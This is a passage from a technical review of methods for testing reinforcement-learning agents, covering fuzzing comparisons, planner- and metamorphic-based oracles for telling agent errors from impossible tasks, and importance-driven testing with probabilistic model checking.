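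| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first in every task, but only its lead in Bipedal Walker is convincing. In Mountain Car, it found 2% more failures than random testing, and each method's results varied by about that much from run to run. In CARLA, it found an average of 291 failures, with a standard deviation of about 160 (55%). With five runs, the standard error is about 72, so its lead of 134 could be chance.

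MDPFuzz alone ranks first in Kang and colleagues' significance tests, but each method gets a single rank across all three tasks combined. They used Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which with five runs cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 for any one task.

Random testing ranked second in Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it. It ranked fourth in CARLA, where the configurations are much more complex.

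### More tests or better tests?

A method can find more failures by running more tests or by choosing tests that fail more often. The next table separates the two.

| Method | Mountain Car, tests | Share failing | Bipedal Walker, tests | Share failing | CARLA, tests | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 0.91% | 444,764 | 1.81% | 2,377 | 6.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 1.31% | 359,301 | 3.32% | 1,909 | 15.2% |
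| QDFuzz | 453,012 | 1.20% | 131,919 | 5.56% | 2,175 | 9.0% |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 0.49% | 100,906 | 1.04% | 2,380 | 7.9% |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1.21% | 87,379 | 1.14% | 2,217 | 6.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1.21% | 7,413 | 1.32% | 2,067 | 3.8% |

MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing because its tests failed more often, 1.4 times as often in Mountain Car, 1.8 times in Bipedal Walker and 2.3 times in CARLA. Kang and colleagues attribute its success largely to its speed, but speed cannot explain its lead over random testing, because it ran 19% to 29% fewer tests in every task. In Mountain Car, its better choice of tests barely made up for the lower number.

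Speed helps explain its lead over QDFuzz in Bipedal Walker, where QDFuzz had the highest share of failing tests but ran only about a third as many tests. In CARLA, the simulator takes up most of the time, so every method ran roughly 2,000 tests and the ranking depended mostly on the share that failed. For a tester with a slow simulator, this share is therefore the main figure to compare.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran few tests partly because they discard seeds and ran out of them, within four hours in Mountain Car and eight in Bipedal Walker. All methods started from 1,000 seeds, and in Bipedal Walker CureFuzz found 1,000 failures in every run. It probably discards a seed after one failure. If so, it could not have found more than 1,000, and the count is a poor guide to how many it could have found without that limit.

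Early stopping also distorts the comparison of how soon each method finds failures. Kang and colleagues measure this by the area under the curve of failures found over time. In Mountain Car, CureFuzz scored 943 and G-Model 7,246. But if CureFuzz's curve had stayed level at 1,045 failures for the eight or more hours after it stopped, those hours would have added at least 8,360 to its score. The score apparently includes only the time when the method was running, so stopping early lowers it.

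They also measure the alterations needed per failure, and report about one for MDPFuzz in Mountain Car. In the table, however, MDPFuzz needed 76 tests to find a failure there. The measure seems to count only the alterations that led to the failing test, not the attempts that passed.

### Why an earlier study ranked the methods the other way round

He et al. had tested three of the same methods in Bipedal Walker, also for 12 hours. They found 658 failures with CureFuzz, 281 with G-Model and 126 with MDPFuzz, which is the reverse of how the three ranked in the 2026 comparison.

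Much of the difference probably comes from MDPFuzz's density calculations. In timings by He and colleagues, MDPFuzz's own computation took 0.97 seconds, apparently per test, and CureFuzz's took 0.011 seconds. At 0.97 seconds per test, MDPFuzz could run at most about 44,500 tests in 12 hours, even if the simulator took no time. The updated version ran 359,301. The original code also had the bugs that Mazouni and Gotlieb found, including alterations that changed nothing.

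CureFuzz may still have been the better method when He and colleagues tested it. But they compared it with a slow and faulty version of MDPFuzz and did not include random testing, which would have shown how low all three counts were.

### How thousands of failures can form two clusters

Because the definition of "unique" is broad, a car that fails from position −0.5000 and again from −0.5001 has two unique failures, even if it makes the same mistake both times. To measure how much the failures differed, Kang and colleagues clustered them. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the configurations, and output diversity is the number among the trajectories.

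They first compressed the data with principal component analysis, which replaces many related numbers with a few that preserve most of the variation. They then chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when failures lie close to others in their cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. They used more clusters only if doing so raised the score by 20%.

This procedure favours small numbers of clusters. The silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so two is the minimum even if all the failures are alike. The score also cannot exceed 1, so if two clusters already score above 0.83, no larger number can improve on that score by 20%. A result of two clusters therefore does not mean that the agent has two faults.

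| Method | Bipedal Walker, input | Bipedal Walker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In Mountain Car, every method scored 2.0 for output and at most 2.8 for input, which is unsurprising because the tests vary only one number.

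In Kang and colleagues' table for Bipedal Walker, SeqDivFuzz has the lowest output diversity. They write that it has the highest, with a score of 8, but 8 is its input diversity, which has a relative standard deviation of 75.5%. Their significance tests also place SeqDivFuzz below random testing, G-Model and QDFuzz for output diversity, and show no significant differences between methods for input diversity. The results therefore do not support their conclusion that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding varied failure behaviour.

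Input diversity may not measure variety. Random testing spreads its tests over the whole range of configurations, yet it scored the minimum in all three tasks. In Bipedal Walker, SeqDivFuzz's 97 failures formed eight clusters on average, while MDPFuzz's 11,945 always formed two. These results would make sense if Kang and colleagues clustered each method's failures separately. A high score would then mean that the failures form clearly separated groups, and failures spread evenly over a wide area would score low.

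Four falls in Bipedal Walker, two from each of two output clusters, give some evidence that the clusters match different faults. In one cluster, the robot lost its support while moving slowly and fell forwards. In the other, it leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards. A developer would probably want to know about both kinds of fall, but four examples are too few to show that clusters generally match faults.

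Kang and colleagues also found that different methods shared almost none of the starting configurations that led to failures, so they recommend combining methods. But when configurations are continuous, even two runs of random testing would rarely share an exact start. The overlap between repeated runs of the same method would have been a useful baseline.

### Repairing the agent with its own failures

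Developers can use the failures they find as training data. Kang and colleagues tried this in Bipedal Walker, since Mountain Car was too simple and CARLA would have needed more than a month of training. For each method, they mixed 10,000 steps from the failing episodes it found with 90,000 steps from the agent's original training. They made each step from a failing episode ten times as likely to be drawn, so slightly more than half of the steps drawn (100,000/190,000) came from failing episodes.

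They then ran the same method again for 12 hours. They also tested each repaired agent on the 1,000 random configurations from the start of the study, where the original agent had failed 16 times. A regression is a failure in a test that the original agent passed. The last two columns of the table follow from the repaired agents' failure and regression rates.

| Source of the failures | Found by the same method, before and after | Failures in 1,000 random tests | Old failures fixed | New failures |
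|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | 26 | 10 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 | 19 | 12 | 15 |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The repairs fixed most of the old failures but caused about as many new ones. QDFuzz had the largest improvement by its own count, at 41.5%, but the agent repaired with it failed slightly more often in the random tests. Kang and colleagues warn that training on failures from G-Model, CureFuzz or random testing may make the agent worse overall, but in their table G-Model's repair lowered the failure rate and QDFuzz's raised it. None of these changes is statistically reliable. Even random testing's 20 new failures against 10 fixed ones give a p-value of about 0.10 in a sign test.

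Several repairs looked less successful when the repaired agents were tested with other methods. After QDFuzz's repair, random testing found 15% more failures than before and MDPFuzz found 31% more. The respective increases were 48% and 26% after CureFuzz's repair, and 28% and 15% after G-Model's. Both He and colleagues and Li and colleagues had reported successful repairs. He and colleagues based this on rerunning CureFuzz, which found 73% fewer failures. The 2026 results show why a repaired agent should be retested with a different method from the one used to repair it.

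Only SeqDivFuzz's repair reduced the number of failures found by all six methods. The reductions ranged from 2.0% to 79.5%, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 17.5%. The 2.0% reduction was in testing with CureFuzz, which found between 785 and 804 failures whichever repair the agent had received. If CureFuzz's count has a ceiling, it cannot show much of the improvement or damage caused by a repair.

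All these percentages are uncertain because the failure counts before repair do not match those in the main experiment. In Bipedal Walker, random testing's count fell from 8,026 in the main experiment to 4,399 in this one, and QDFuzz's fell from 7,330 to 2,418, although the task and the 12-hour limit appear to be the same. The paper does not explain the drops, and random testing had varied by only 0.9% between runs in the main experiment. If the counts fell because the computer ran fewer tests, a change in speed could also account for part of the apparent improvement after repair. Failures per test would have been a safer measure.

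### Predicting a fall from the last 25 steps

Kang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise when the walking robot was about to fall. Each example was a sequence of 25 steps, and 30% of the examples came from failures. A classifier trained on one method's failures was usually more than 95% accurate on another's, and the lowest accuracy was 93.2%.

However, the sequences from failing episodes were always the last 25 steps before the fall, when the robot may already have been toppling. The experiment therefore shows that falls found by different methods look alike just before they happen, but not that the classifier could warn early enough to prevent one. SMARLA, the monitor developed from STARLA, had a harder task because it had to assess episodes from their first steps onwards.

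The accuracy figures also don't show how many failures the classifiers missed. The classifier with 93.2% accuracy raised false alarms on only 0.24% of the successful examples, so nearly all its errors were missed failures. Since 30% of the examples were failures, it must have missed about 22% of the failures.

Even at this low rate, false alarms could outnumber real failures in use. An episode of 300 steps contains 12 separate sequences of 25 steps. If the errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.24% per sequence produces a false alarm in about 2.8% of successful episodes, while the original agent fails in 1.6% of episodes.

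### Prior Random Testing: starting with the hardest configurations

MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QDFuzz all use low rewards to decide which tests to alter. Lin and colleagues argue that this works poorly for strong agents, which earn high rewards almost everywhere. The remaining differences in reward may have little to do with danger. In Lunar Lander, the agent earned low rewards for some safe landings after moderate pushes, while the failures followed strong pushes down and to the right. A search for low rewards can therefore spend its time on safe landings instead of finding failures.

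Their alternative, Prior Random Testing, relies on the tester's judgement about which configurations are hardest. It does not learn from failures already found. For Cart Pole, the tester might expect the most trouble when the cart starts far from the centre with the pole tilting and moving fast. These values lie at the edges of their ranges, where the method starts by default:

1. For each number in the configuration, find the point farthest from all values tested so far.
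2. Choose the number with the largest such distance relative to its range, and give the new test a value at or near that point.
3. Keep only the earlier tests with similar values for that number, and repeat the process for the remaining numbers.

Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest test, while the upper edge is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next value is close to 1. The method tests the edges early because a point there has neighbours on only one side. Later tests fill the gaps, which gives the method a chance of finding failures the tester did not expect.

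The method adds some randomness to the chosen value. In a gap of width w with midpoint m, it draws u uniformly between −1 and 1 and uses

x = m ± |u|^λ · w/2,

with the sign of u. Lin and colleagues set λ, the confidence in the chosen location, to 20, which keeps about 89% of values within a tenth of the half-width from the midpoint. With λ = 1, the value could fall anywhere in the gap with equal probability.

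If the hardest configurations are not at the edges, the tester adds a mapping. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be near the bottom of the valley with no speed, which is in the middle of both the position and speed ranges. Their mapping swaps edge values with middle values, so the early tests start near the middle.

The 2026 comparison measured the number of tests needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. All four agents had failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests.

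| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed between 58% and 87% fewer tests than random testing, which supports Lin and colleagues' claim of a reduction of over 50%. Its differences from random testing were statistically significant in all four tasks, but its leads over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search in Humanoid were not significant.

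In Mountain Car, the failures were some way from the predicted location, and MDPFuzz needed far fewer tests than random testing because low rewards surrounded the failures. But its count of 96 tests apparently excludes the 2,000 passing random tests it received as seeds. Including them would bring the total to about 2,100, close to the figure for random testing. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would also have a 67% chance of containing a failure. In Cart Pole, 2,000 random tests would contain four or five failures on average, so a tester who had to create the seeds would normally find a failure before starting the fuzzer.

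Prior Random Testing also benefits from how the researchers defined the tasks. They set the ranges themselves and widened some standard ones. Wider ranges put harder configurations at the edges, where the method tests first. In Lin and colleagues' further tests of agents trained with eight algorithms, many failures clustered in the expected regions, but others were scattered elsewhere. A tester who guesses the wrong region still gets evenly spread tests, but with less of an advantage over random testing.

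Prior Random Testing is designed to find a first failure quickly, and it doesn't concentrate on an area after finding one. Kang and colleagues counted all failures over 12 hours, which favours methods that keep altering a test that has found a failure. The good results for Prior Random Testing and MDPFuzz are therefore compatible, and a tester could use Prior Random Testing to find starting points for MDPFuzz. Lin and colleagues suggest such combinations as future work.

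Differences in code make studies even harder to compare. Lin and colleagues found that CureFuzz's published settings did not match the formulas in its paper, and that G-Model's training failed to converge, so it produced configurations outside the permitted range. Gimitest, the shared tool from Gross and colleagues, lets testers apply random testing, evolutionary search and fuzzing to the same agent without writing a separate simulator connection for each method. It cannot yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues have not studied its use with external simulators such as CARLA.

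## AIProbe and planning oracles: telling agent errors from impossible tasks

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Suppose a test generator starts the car 15 metres from a wall that blocks the whole road. The car will crash whatever the policy does, so the crash is not evidence of a fault in the policy. If the car starts 40 metres away and still crashes, the policy is at fault.

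Few environments have a formula like this, and a large share of failures can be unavoidable. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) searched for ways out of the situations in which a Lunar Lander agent had crashed, and concluded that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable under any policy. Their test generator had flown the lander partly at random for up to 25 steps at a time, which can leave it in a "bad state" in the Mario study's sense.

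### How AIProbe reaches a verdict

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIProbe, which gives each task to both the agent and a search-based planner. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner completes the task, and to the environment if the planner finds no solution.

The simplest task is Lava, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. A configuration sets the size of the grid, from 3 to 50 squares a side, and the number of lava tiles, from none to the whole grid. AIProbe picks these values by Latin hypercube sampling, which here divides each parameter's range into 100 equal intervals and takes one value from each. This covers each parameter evenly, but the 100 samples reach only 100 of the 10,000 pairs of intervals. AIProbe then samples the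 start, the goal and the positions of the lava in the same way, for 10,000 tests per run.

The planner has the same actions as the agent but doesn't use its network or its rewards. It also doesn't know the rules of the environment, so it learns what actions do by trying them in the simulator:

1. Estimate how many actions the goal is away.
2. Try several random sequences of that many actions.
3. Repeat from the state where each sequence ends.
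4. After a crash or another unsafe state, go back one step and try a different way.
5. Stop at the goal or at a maximum search depth.

If this finds nothing, a breadth-first search tries every single action, then every pair of actions, and so on, to confirm that the task is impossible. The possible outcomes are:

| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planner finds a plan | pass | agent error |
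| Planner finds no plan | the planner missed a solution | environment error |
| Planner runs out of time | pass | undecided |

Mehta and colleagues look for agent errors only in tasks that the planner solved. Running the agent on the other tasks too would be an easy way to check the planner. In Cooperative Navigation, the planner classified an average of 47.8 tasks as impossible, and the agents failed 98.2 of the possible ones. If the agents had also failed every impossible task, they would have failed 146 tests in total, but they failed only 139. If these figures describe the same runs, the agents completed, on average, at least seven tasks per run that the planner had classified as impossible.

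### What AIProbe found

The comparison tested AIProbe against two fuzzers on five tasks. The table gives averages per run, and each run lasted 12 hours for the fuzzers and 10,000 tests for AIProbe. The last two columns contain AIProbe's verdicts.

| Task | Unique failures, MDPFuzz | Unique failures, CureFuzz | Unique failures, AIProbe | Impossible tasks | Agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9 | 17 | 54 | 25 | 263 |
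| Cooperative Navigation | 52 | 85 | 139 | 48 | 98 |
| Bipedal Walker | 126 | 658 | 7,880 | no verdict | no verdict |
| Flappy Bird | 3,125 | 1,377 | 7,277 | 933 | 268 |
| Lava | 2,160 | 213,585 | 6,776 | 6,815 | 0 |

AIProbe found the most unique failures in four of the five tasks, but a high count can come entirely from impossible tasks. In Lava, the agent plans its route with an accurate model and made no errors, so all of AIProbe's failures there were impossible tasks. CureFuzz's 213,585 failures in Lava presumably were too.

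AIProbe's largest lead is in Bipedal Walker, where it can't tell agent errors from impossible tasks because its planner needs a deterministic simulator. The robot failed 79% of AIProbe's tests, compared with 1.6% of the random tests by Kang and colleagues. Mehta and colleagues required the robot to stay upright for 2,000 steps instead of 300, and some of the terrain may have been impassable. The two fuzzers' counts are identical to those He and colleagues published in 2024, so they probably come from that study, which used the slow and faulty version of MDPFuzz.

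The ACAS Xu figures contradict each other. An agent with 54 failures can't have made 263 errors, and another table in the paper gives 483 failures for the same agent.

Mehta and colleagues also damaged the agents on purpose by hiding part of the state from them, leaving penalties out of the reward, or both. In Cooperative Navigation, agent errors rose from 98 to 4,688 when the agents could not see each other, and to 8,998 when they also had no penalty for collisions. In ACAS Xu, however, errors fell from 263 to between 96 and 125, because the damaged agents flew faster and got out of the way. An "agent error" therefore means only that the agent failed a task it could have completed. AIProbe is not meant to locate defects in the training.

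In a further experiment, the language model GPT-4o wrote 10,000 tests that the agent was likely to fail. In Lava, the number of failures rose from 6,815 to 8,793. Since the agent had made no errors in AIProbe's tests, GPT-4o had probably just written more impossible tasks.

### What a planner can and cannot prove

In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. A timeout does not show whether a task is possible. In a separate comparison, extending the limit from 30 to 90 minutes hardly reduced the number of unfinished searches. At 90 minutes each, the unfinished searches alone took about 11,500 hours of computation per run.

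Some of the "impossible" verdicts are also doubtful. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search classified 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search could confirm only 20. A search that samples action sequences at random may stop before it has tried them all. Only an exhaustive search can prove that no solution exists, and this was practical in Lava, where both searches found 3,062 possible tasks and 6,938 impossible ones.

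A successful plan is convincing evidence that a task was possible if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, the plan may have worked only by luck, as pressing "up" between the two holes on the ice sometimes does. The planner can also use information the agent lacks. If it has already simulated the scene, it can brake before a pedestrian comes into view from behind a parked van, but a policy relying on the car's cameras could do this only by slowing down for every van. A fairer standard in a random environment is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve, but calculating it exactly requires a model of the environment.

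### Comparing harder and easier versions of a task

Eniser and colleagues avoid planning. Suppose the car stops in time when the wall is 30 metres away but hits it when the wall is 40 metres away. The same braking would have been enough at 40 metres, so the crash was avoidable, and the tester can tell this without knowing the braking formula. This is an example of metamorphic testing, which helps when testers don't know the correct output for an input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare.

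Let p(s) be the agent's probability of failing from state s, and p\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If state t is a relaxed (easier) version of s, then p\*(t) ≤ p\*(s). An agent that does worse on the easier version has

p(t) > p(s) ≥ p\*(s) ≥ p\*(t),

so it fails from t more often than necessary.

One of the three tasks, Highway, is a two-lane road on which the other cars never change lane or speed. When the agent crashes, the oracle adds one car at a safe distance and runs the agent again with the same random seed. It tries up to 500 such changes. If an extra car ahead makes the agent change lane earlier and get through, the same driving would also have worked without that car, so the original crash was avoidable. If the agent passes the original test, the oracle can instead remove cars and check whether the agent crashes in the easier version.

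Highway is simple enough to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable under the chosen seeds. On average, 79.8 failures were avoidable, and the oracle confirmed 71.2 of them (89%). A cruder rule, which requires the agent to choose the same action in both versions, confirmed 40.3. The oracle also confirmed an average of 59.1 failures in Lunar Lander, where raising the ground makes landing harder. In Bipedal Walker, where rougher terrain makes the task harder, it confirmed an average of 13.3.

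The metamorphic oracle can't detect a fault in an agent that fails every version of a task. A car that never brakes hits the wall from both 30 and 40 metres, so comparing the two runs doesn't reveal the fault, but a planner would. Gross and colleagues, whose tool Gimitest supports metamorphic tests, likewise describe metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour.

The harder version also has to be harder for every policy. Adding a car meets this condition in Highway because the other cars don't react. In more realistic traffic, an extra car could slow down the vehicles behind it and open a gap for the agent. The agent could then pass the harder version even if the original crash was unavoidable.

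Results under a fixed seed can still depend on luck, so Eniser and colleagues also estimate failure probabilities from 50 runs per state and compare each state with up to 500 harder ones. So many comparisons can produce false alarms. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time from a certain state, no policy can do better, and the cars added to make the state harder make no difference. If the agent fails 5 of its 50 runs there and the runs are independent, each "harder" version has a 43% chance of showing fewer than 5 failures, so the oracle will almost certainly report a flaw that doesn't exist. In Highway, the oracle reported 553 states and the exact count was 589, but the totals could be this close even with many false alarms if it missed a similar number of real flaws.

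Someone also has to design the harder and easier versions for each environment. For planning problems with a formal description, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) presents a method for deriving them automatically. The method uses simulation relations, in which every move from the harder state has a counterpart from the easier one, and the two resulting states are related in the same way.

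### Finding a better plan

A policy can also reach the goal at a higher cost than necessary. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better, either by reaching the goal when the tested policy doesn't or by reaching it at a lower cost.

Steinmetz and colleagues prove that upper and lower bounds on the best possible result can confirm a bug in a policy only if they come with a plan that beats the policy. Suppose a policy delivers a parcel at a cost of 12. A plan that costs 9 confirms a bug, since the policy's cost is at least 3 above the minimum. A proof that no plan can cost less than 8 doesn't, because 12 may still be the lowest possible cost.

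The Lookahead oracle tries every pair of opening moves and then follows the policy. If two moves with a total cost of 2 lead to a state from which the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 7, the oracle has found a plan with a total cost of 9. This takes much less computation than planning the whole route, but it misses any improvement that needs more than two unusual moves at the start.

The definition covers everything the policy does from a state onward, because judging actions one at a time can miss a fault. For example, a robot might be in one of two connected rooms, each with its own exit, and follow a policy that always moves it to the other room. If the only goal is to get out, neither move is a mistake by itself, since the robot can still leave from the next room, but under this policy it never does.

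Steinmetz and colleagues tested policies for standard deterministic planning problems. Their test generator favoured states from which the policy did badly. They used an exact method to determine which failures were avoidable. The table gives averages for five of the problems.

| Problem | States tested | Failures | Avoidable | Confirmed by Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 100% | 65% |
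| Transport | 151 | 100 | 100% | 98% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 139 | 131 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% | 0% |

The Spanner policy failed from 98% of the states, but only because the task was already impossible from those states. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners along a one-way path, so the policy can't go back for a spanner that the test generator has already walked past. The generator had skipped states that a quick calculation showed to be unsolvable, so such a filter is not enough alone. In Blocksworld and Transport, the policy can undo every action, so every state has a solution and the tester can attribute every failure to the policy without any search.

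### Using a second policy as the check

A planner would be impractical for the driving tests in the 2026 fuzzing comparison. Each CARLA configuration has 66 numbers, and whether the task is possible depends on many constraints that nobody has written down. Kang and colleagues therefore used a second policy, the most reliable one available for each task. In random tests, these policies never failed in Mountain Car or Bipedal Walker and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA.

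This check needs only one extra run per failure. The second policy also has to act without knowing what will happen next, so its success is more realistic evidence than a plan found by trial and error. But a single success in a random environment can be luck, and the second policy may have better sensors than the agent under test.

The check also discards every failure that the two policies share, including avoidable ones. In random CARLA tests, the agent under test failed 7.2% of the time and the second policy 2.5%, so they could have shared at most about a third of the agent's failures. The share may be higher in fuzzed tests, since fuzzers look for difficult configurations. Policies trained in the same simulator may also have the same weaknesses. If neither has learned to expect a stopped car just after a bend, the check will discard every collision of that kind as invalid.

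In a deterministic environment, a success by any of these methods proves that the failure was avoidable, so a tester can combine them. It makes sense to start with the second policy, then try harder versions of the tests it also fails, and run the planner only on what remains. Failures still unexplained belong in a separate "undecided" count, unless an exhaustive search has shown that the task was impossible.

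## Importance-driven testing: choosing tests with a model of the environment

A tester with a model of the environment can calculate the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve, and so judge a policy fairly even when chance affects the outcome. Pranger and colleagues, who presented their method at NeurIPS in December 2024, also use the model to choose the tests. They check which action the policy takes in the states where the choice makes the most difference, calculate what those actions imply for all the other states, and repeat the process until the remaining choices hardly matter.

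### The best and worst that any policy could do

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system with known probabilities is to satisfy a stated property, such as "the robot never enters a hole". Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms work correctly. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers and wireless protocols, usually with general-purpose tools such as PRISM and Storm.

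An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so the probability of staying safe depends on the policy. The model checker calculates the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies. The open choices here are the decisions of a policy that the tester has not yet examined, whereas in a security model they are an attacker's possible moves.

For a limited number of steps, the calculation works backwards from the end. Let e_opt(s, n) be the highest probability of staying safe for n steps from state s. With no steps left, it is 1 on the ice and 0 in a hole. With more steps left, it is

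e_opt(s, n) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · e_opt(s′, n − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

In the square with a hole on either side, the best choice with one step remaining is "left" or "right", which keeps the robot safe with probability 2/3. With three steps remaining, pressing "left" has three equally likely results. The robot falls, or it moves up to the top row and can stay safe there, or it moves down to a square where the best play over the last two steps is safe with probability 8/9. The probability of staying safe is therefore (0 + 1 + 8/9)/3, or about 63%. Repeating such updates until the values settle, a method called value iteration, gives the highest probability of staying safe over an unlimited number of steps. Using the worst action in each update instead of the best gives the lowest probability.

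The same method can calculate the probability of reaching the goal. With no limit on the number of steps, the best policy gets from the start to the goal with probability 14/17, or about 82%. A robot that is trying to reach the goal and falls in 18% of its episodes may therefore already be following the best policy.

### Ranking the states

Pranger and colleagues start with an MDP, a deterministic policy, a safety property and a threshold δ, such as a 95% probability of staying safe. For each state, they calculate an optimistic estimate, e_opt, and a pessimistic estimate, e_pes, which are the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe. The policy's own probability must lie between the two. This allows three verdicts:

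- If e_pes(s) ≥ δ, the state is safe, because even the worst remaining choices would meet the threshold.
- If e_opt(s) < δ, the state is failing, because even the best remaining choices would not.
- Otherwise, the state is undecided.

The paper's text uses "≤" in the rule for failing states, but its algorithm uses "<". The algorithm must be right, because with a threshold of 1 the rule in the text would label every state as failing.

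To decide where to look next, the method compares actions. The value e_opt(s, a, n) is the probability of staying safe if the policy takes action a in s and makes the best possible choices afterwards. The rank of a state is the largest difference between any two actions:

rank(s, n) = max over a, a′ of [e_opt(s, a, n) − e_opt(s, a′, n)].

Between the two holes, with one step remaining, "left" is safe with probability 2/3 and "up" with probability 1/3, so the rank is the difference, 1/3. Risk that no action can remove does not affect the rank. The rank also measures how much a choice matters, whereas the Mario study only distinguished boundary states from other states.

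The procedure is a loop:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state and give the verdicts.
2. Stop if the two estimates are nearly equal everywhere, for example within 0.05.
3. Rank the states.
4. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states, which means showing it each state and recording its action.
5. Delete all other actions in those states from the model, and return to step 1.

Each deletion leaves fewer possible policies, so the optimistic estimate can only fall and the pessimistic one can only rise. The loop always ends, because in the worst case it continues until every state has a single action and the two estimates are equal. A state whose probability is very close to the threshold may still be undecided when the loop stops, because its two estimates can lie on either side of the threshold.

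### Two decisions, one or two queries

Suppose an environment has two decisions. In s0, action a leads to s1 and action b leads to safety. In s1, "left" leads to safety and "right" leads to an accident.

```
s0 --a--> s1 --left---> safe
s0 --b--> safe
          s1 --right--> accident
```

With a threshold of 1, the estimates and ranks develop as follows:

| What the tester knows | s0: e_opt, e_pes | Rank of s0 | s1: e_opt, e_pes | Rank of s1 |
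|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Policy goes left in s1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Policy goes right in s1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right in s1, and a in s0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right in s1, and b in s0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

At first, the choice in s0 does not affect the optimistic estimate, because a policy that takes action a can still go left afterwards. The tester therefore queries s1 first. If the policy goes left there, both states are safe, even though the tester never queried s0. The pessimistic estimate assumes the worst action in s0, and with "right" deleted from s1, even that action leads to safety. If a thousand other states led only to s0 or s1, the same query would prove all of them safe.

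If the policy moves right in s1, an accident is certain. Action a now leads to the accident and b is safe, so the rank of s0 rises from 0 to 1, and one more query, in s0, shows which action the policy takes. In a larger environment, the ranking works backwards from each accident in the same way until it reaches states where the policy avoids the danger.

If the ranking compared pessimistic estimates, s0 would start with a rank of 1, because action a might lead to an accident and b can't. The tester might then query s0 unnecessarily, since going left in s1 makes both actions in s0 safe.

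Testers can reasonably ignore states of rank 0 when testing for safety, because if no single choice in any state lowers the chance of staying safe, no sequence of choices can lower it either. This does not hold for reaching a goal. The robot described earlier keeps moving between two rooms, each with an exit. Changing rooms never puts the exit out of reach, so both states have rank 0, but the robot never leaves. Pranger and colleagues restrict the method to safety properties. When they test performance, they use the expected reward within a fixed number of steps, so that wasted moves reduce the score.

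Many decisions with small ranks can together create a large risk. If a wrong choice at each of fifty consecutive decisions carries a 1% risk, each decision has a rank of only 0.01, but a policy that chose wrongly every time would survive with a probability of 61% (0.99⁵⁰). In the gridworld experiment below, the group did not query states with ranks close to 0. In an environment with many such decisions, skipping these states could leave them undecided, but would not wrongly declare them safe.

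Pranger and colleagues call their test selection optimal because it always queries the states most critical for safety. It may still use more queries than necessary, because a decision that affects one state can have the same rank as a decision that affects a thousand, and the method does not prioritize either.

### A gridworld settled with 33 queries

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid without touching lava. It could face in four directions, which gives 196 states. The squares around the lava were slippery, and an agent trying to move forward from one reached the intended square only a third of the time. The threshold was 1, so a state counted as safe only if the agent was certain never to enter the lava.

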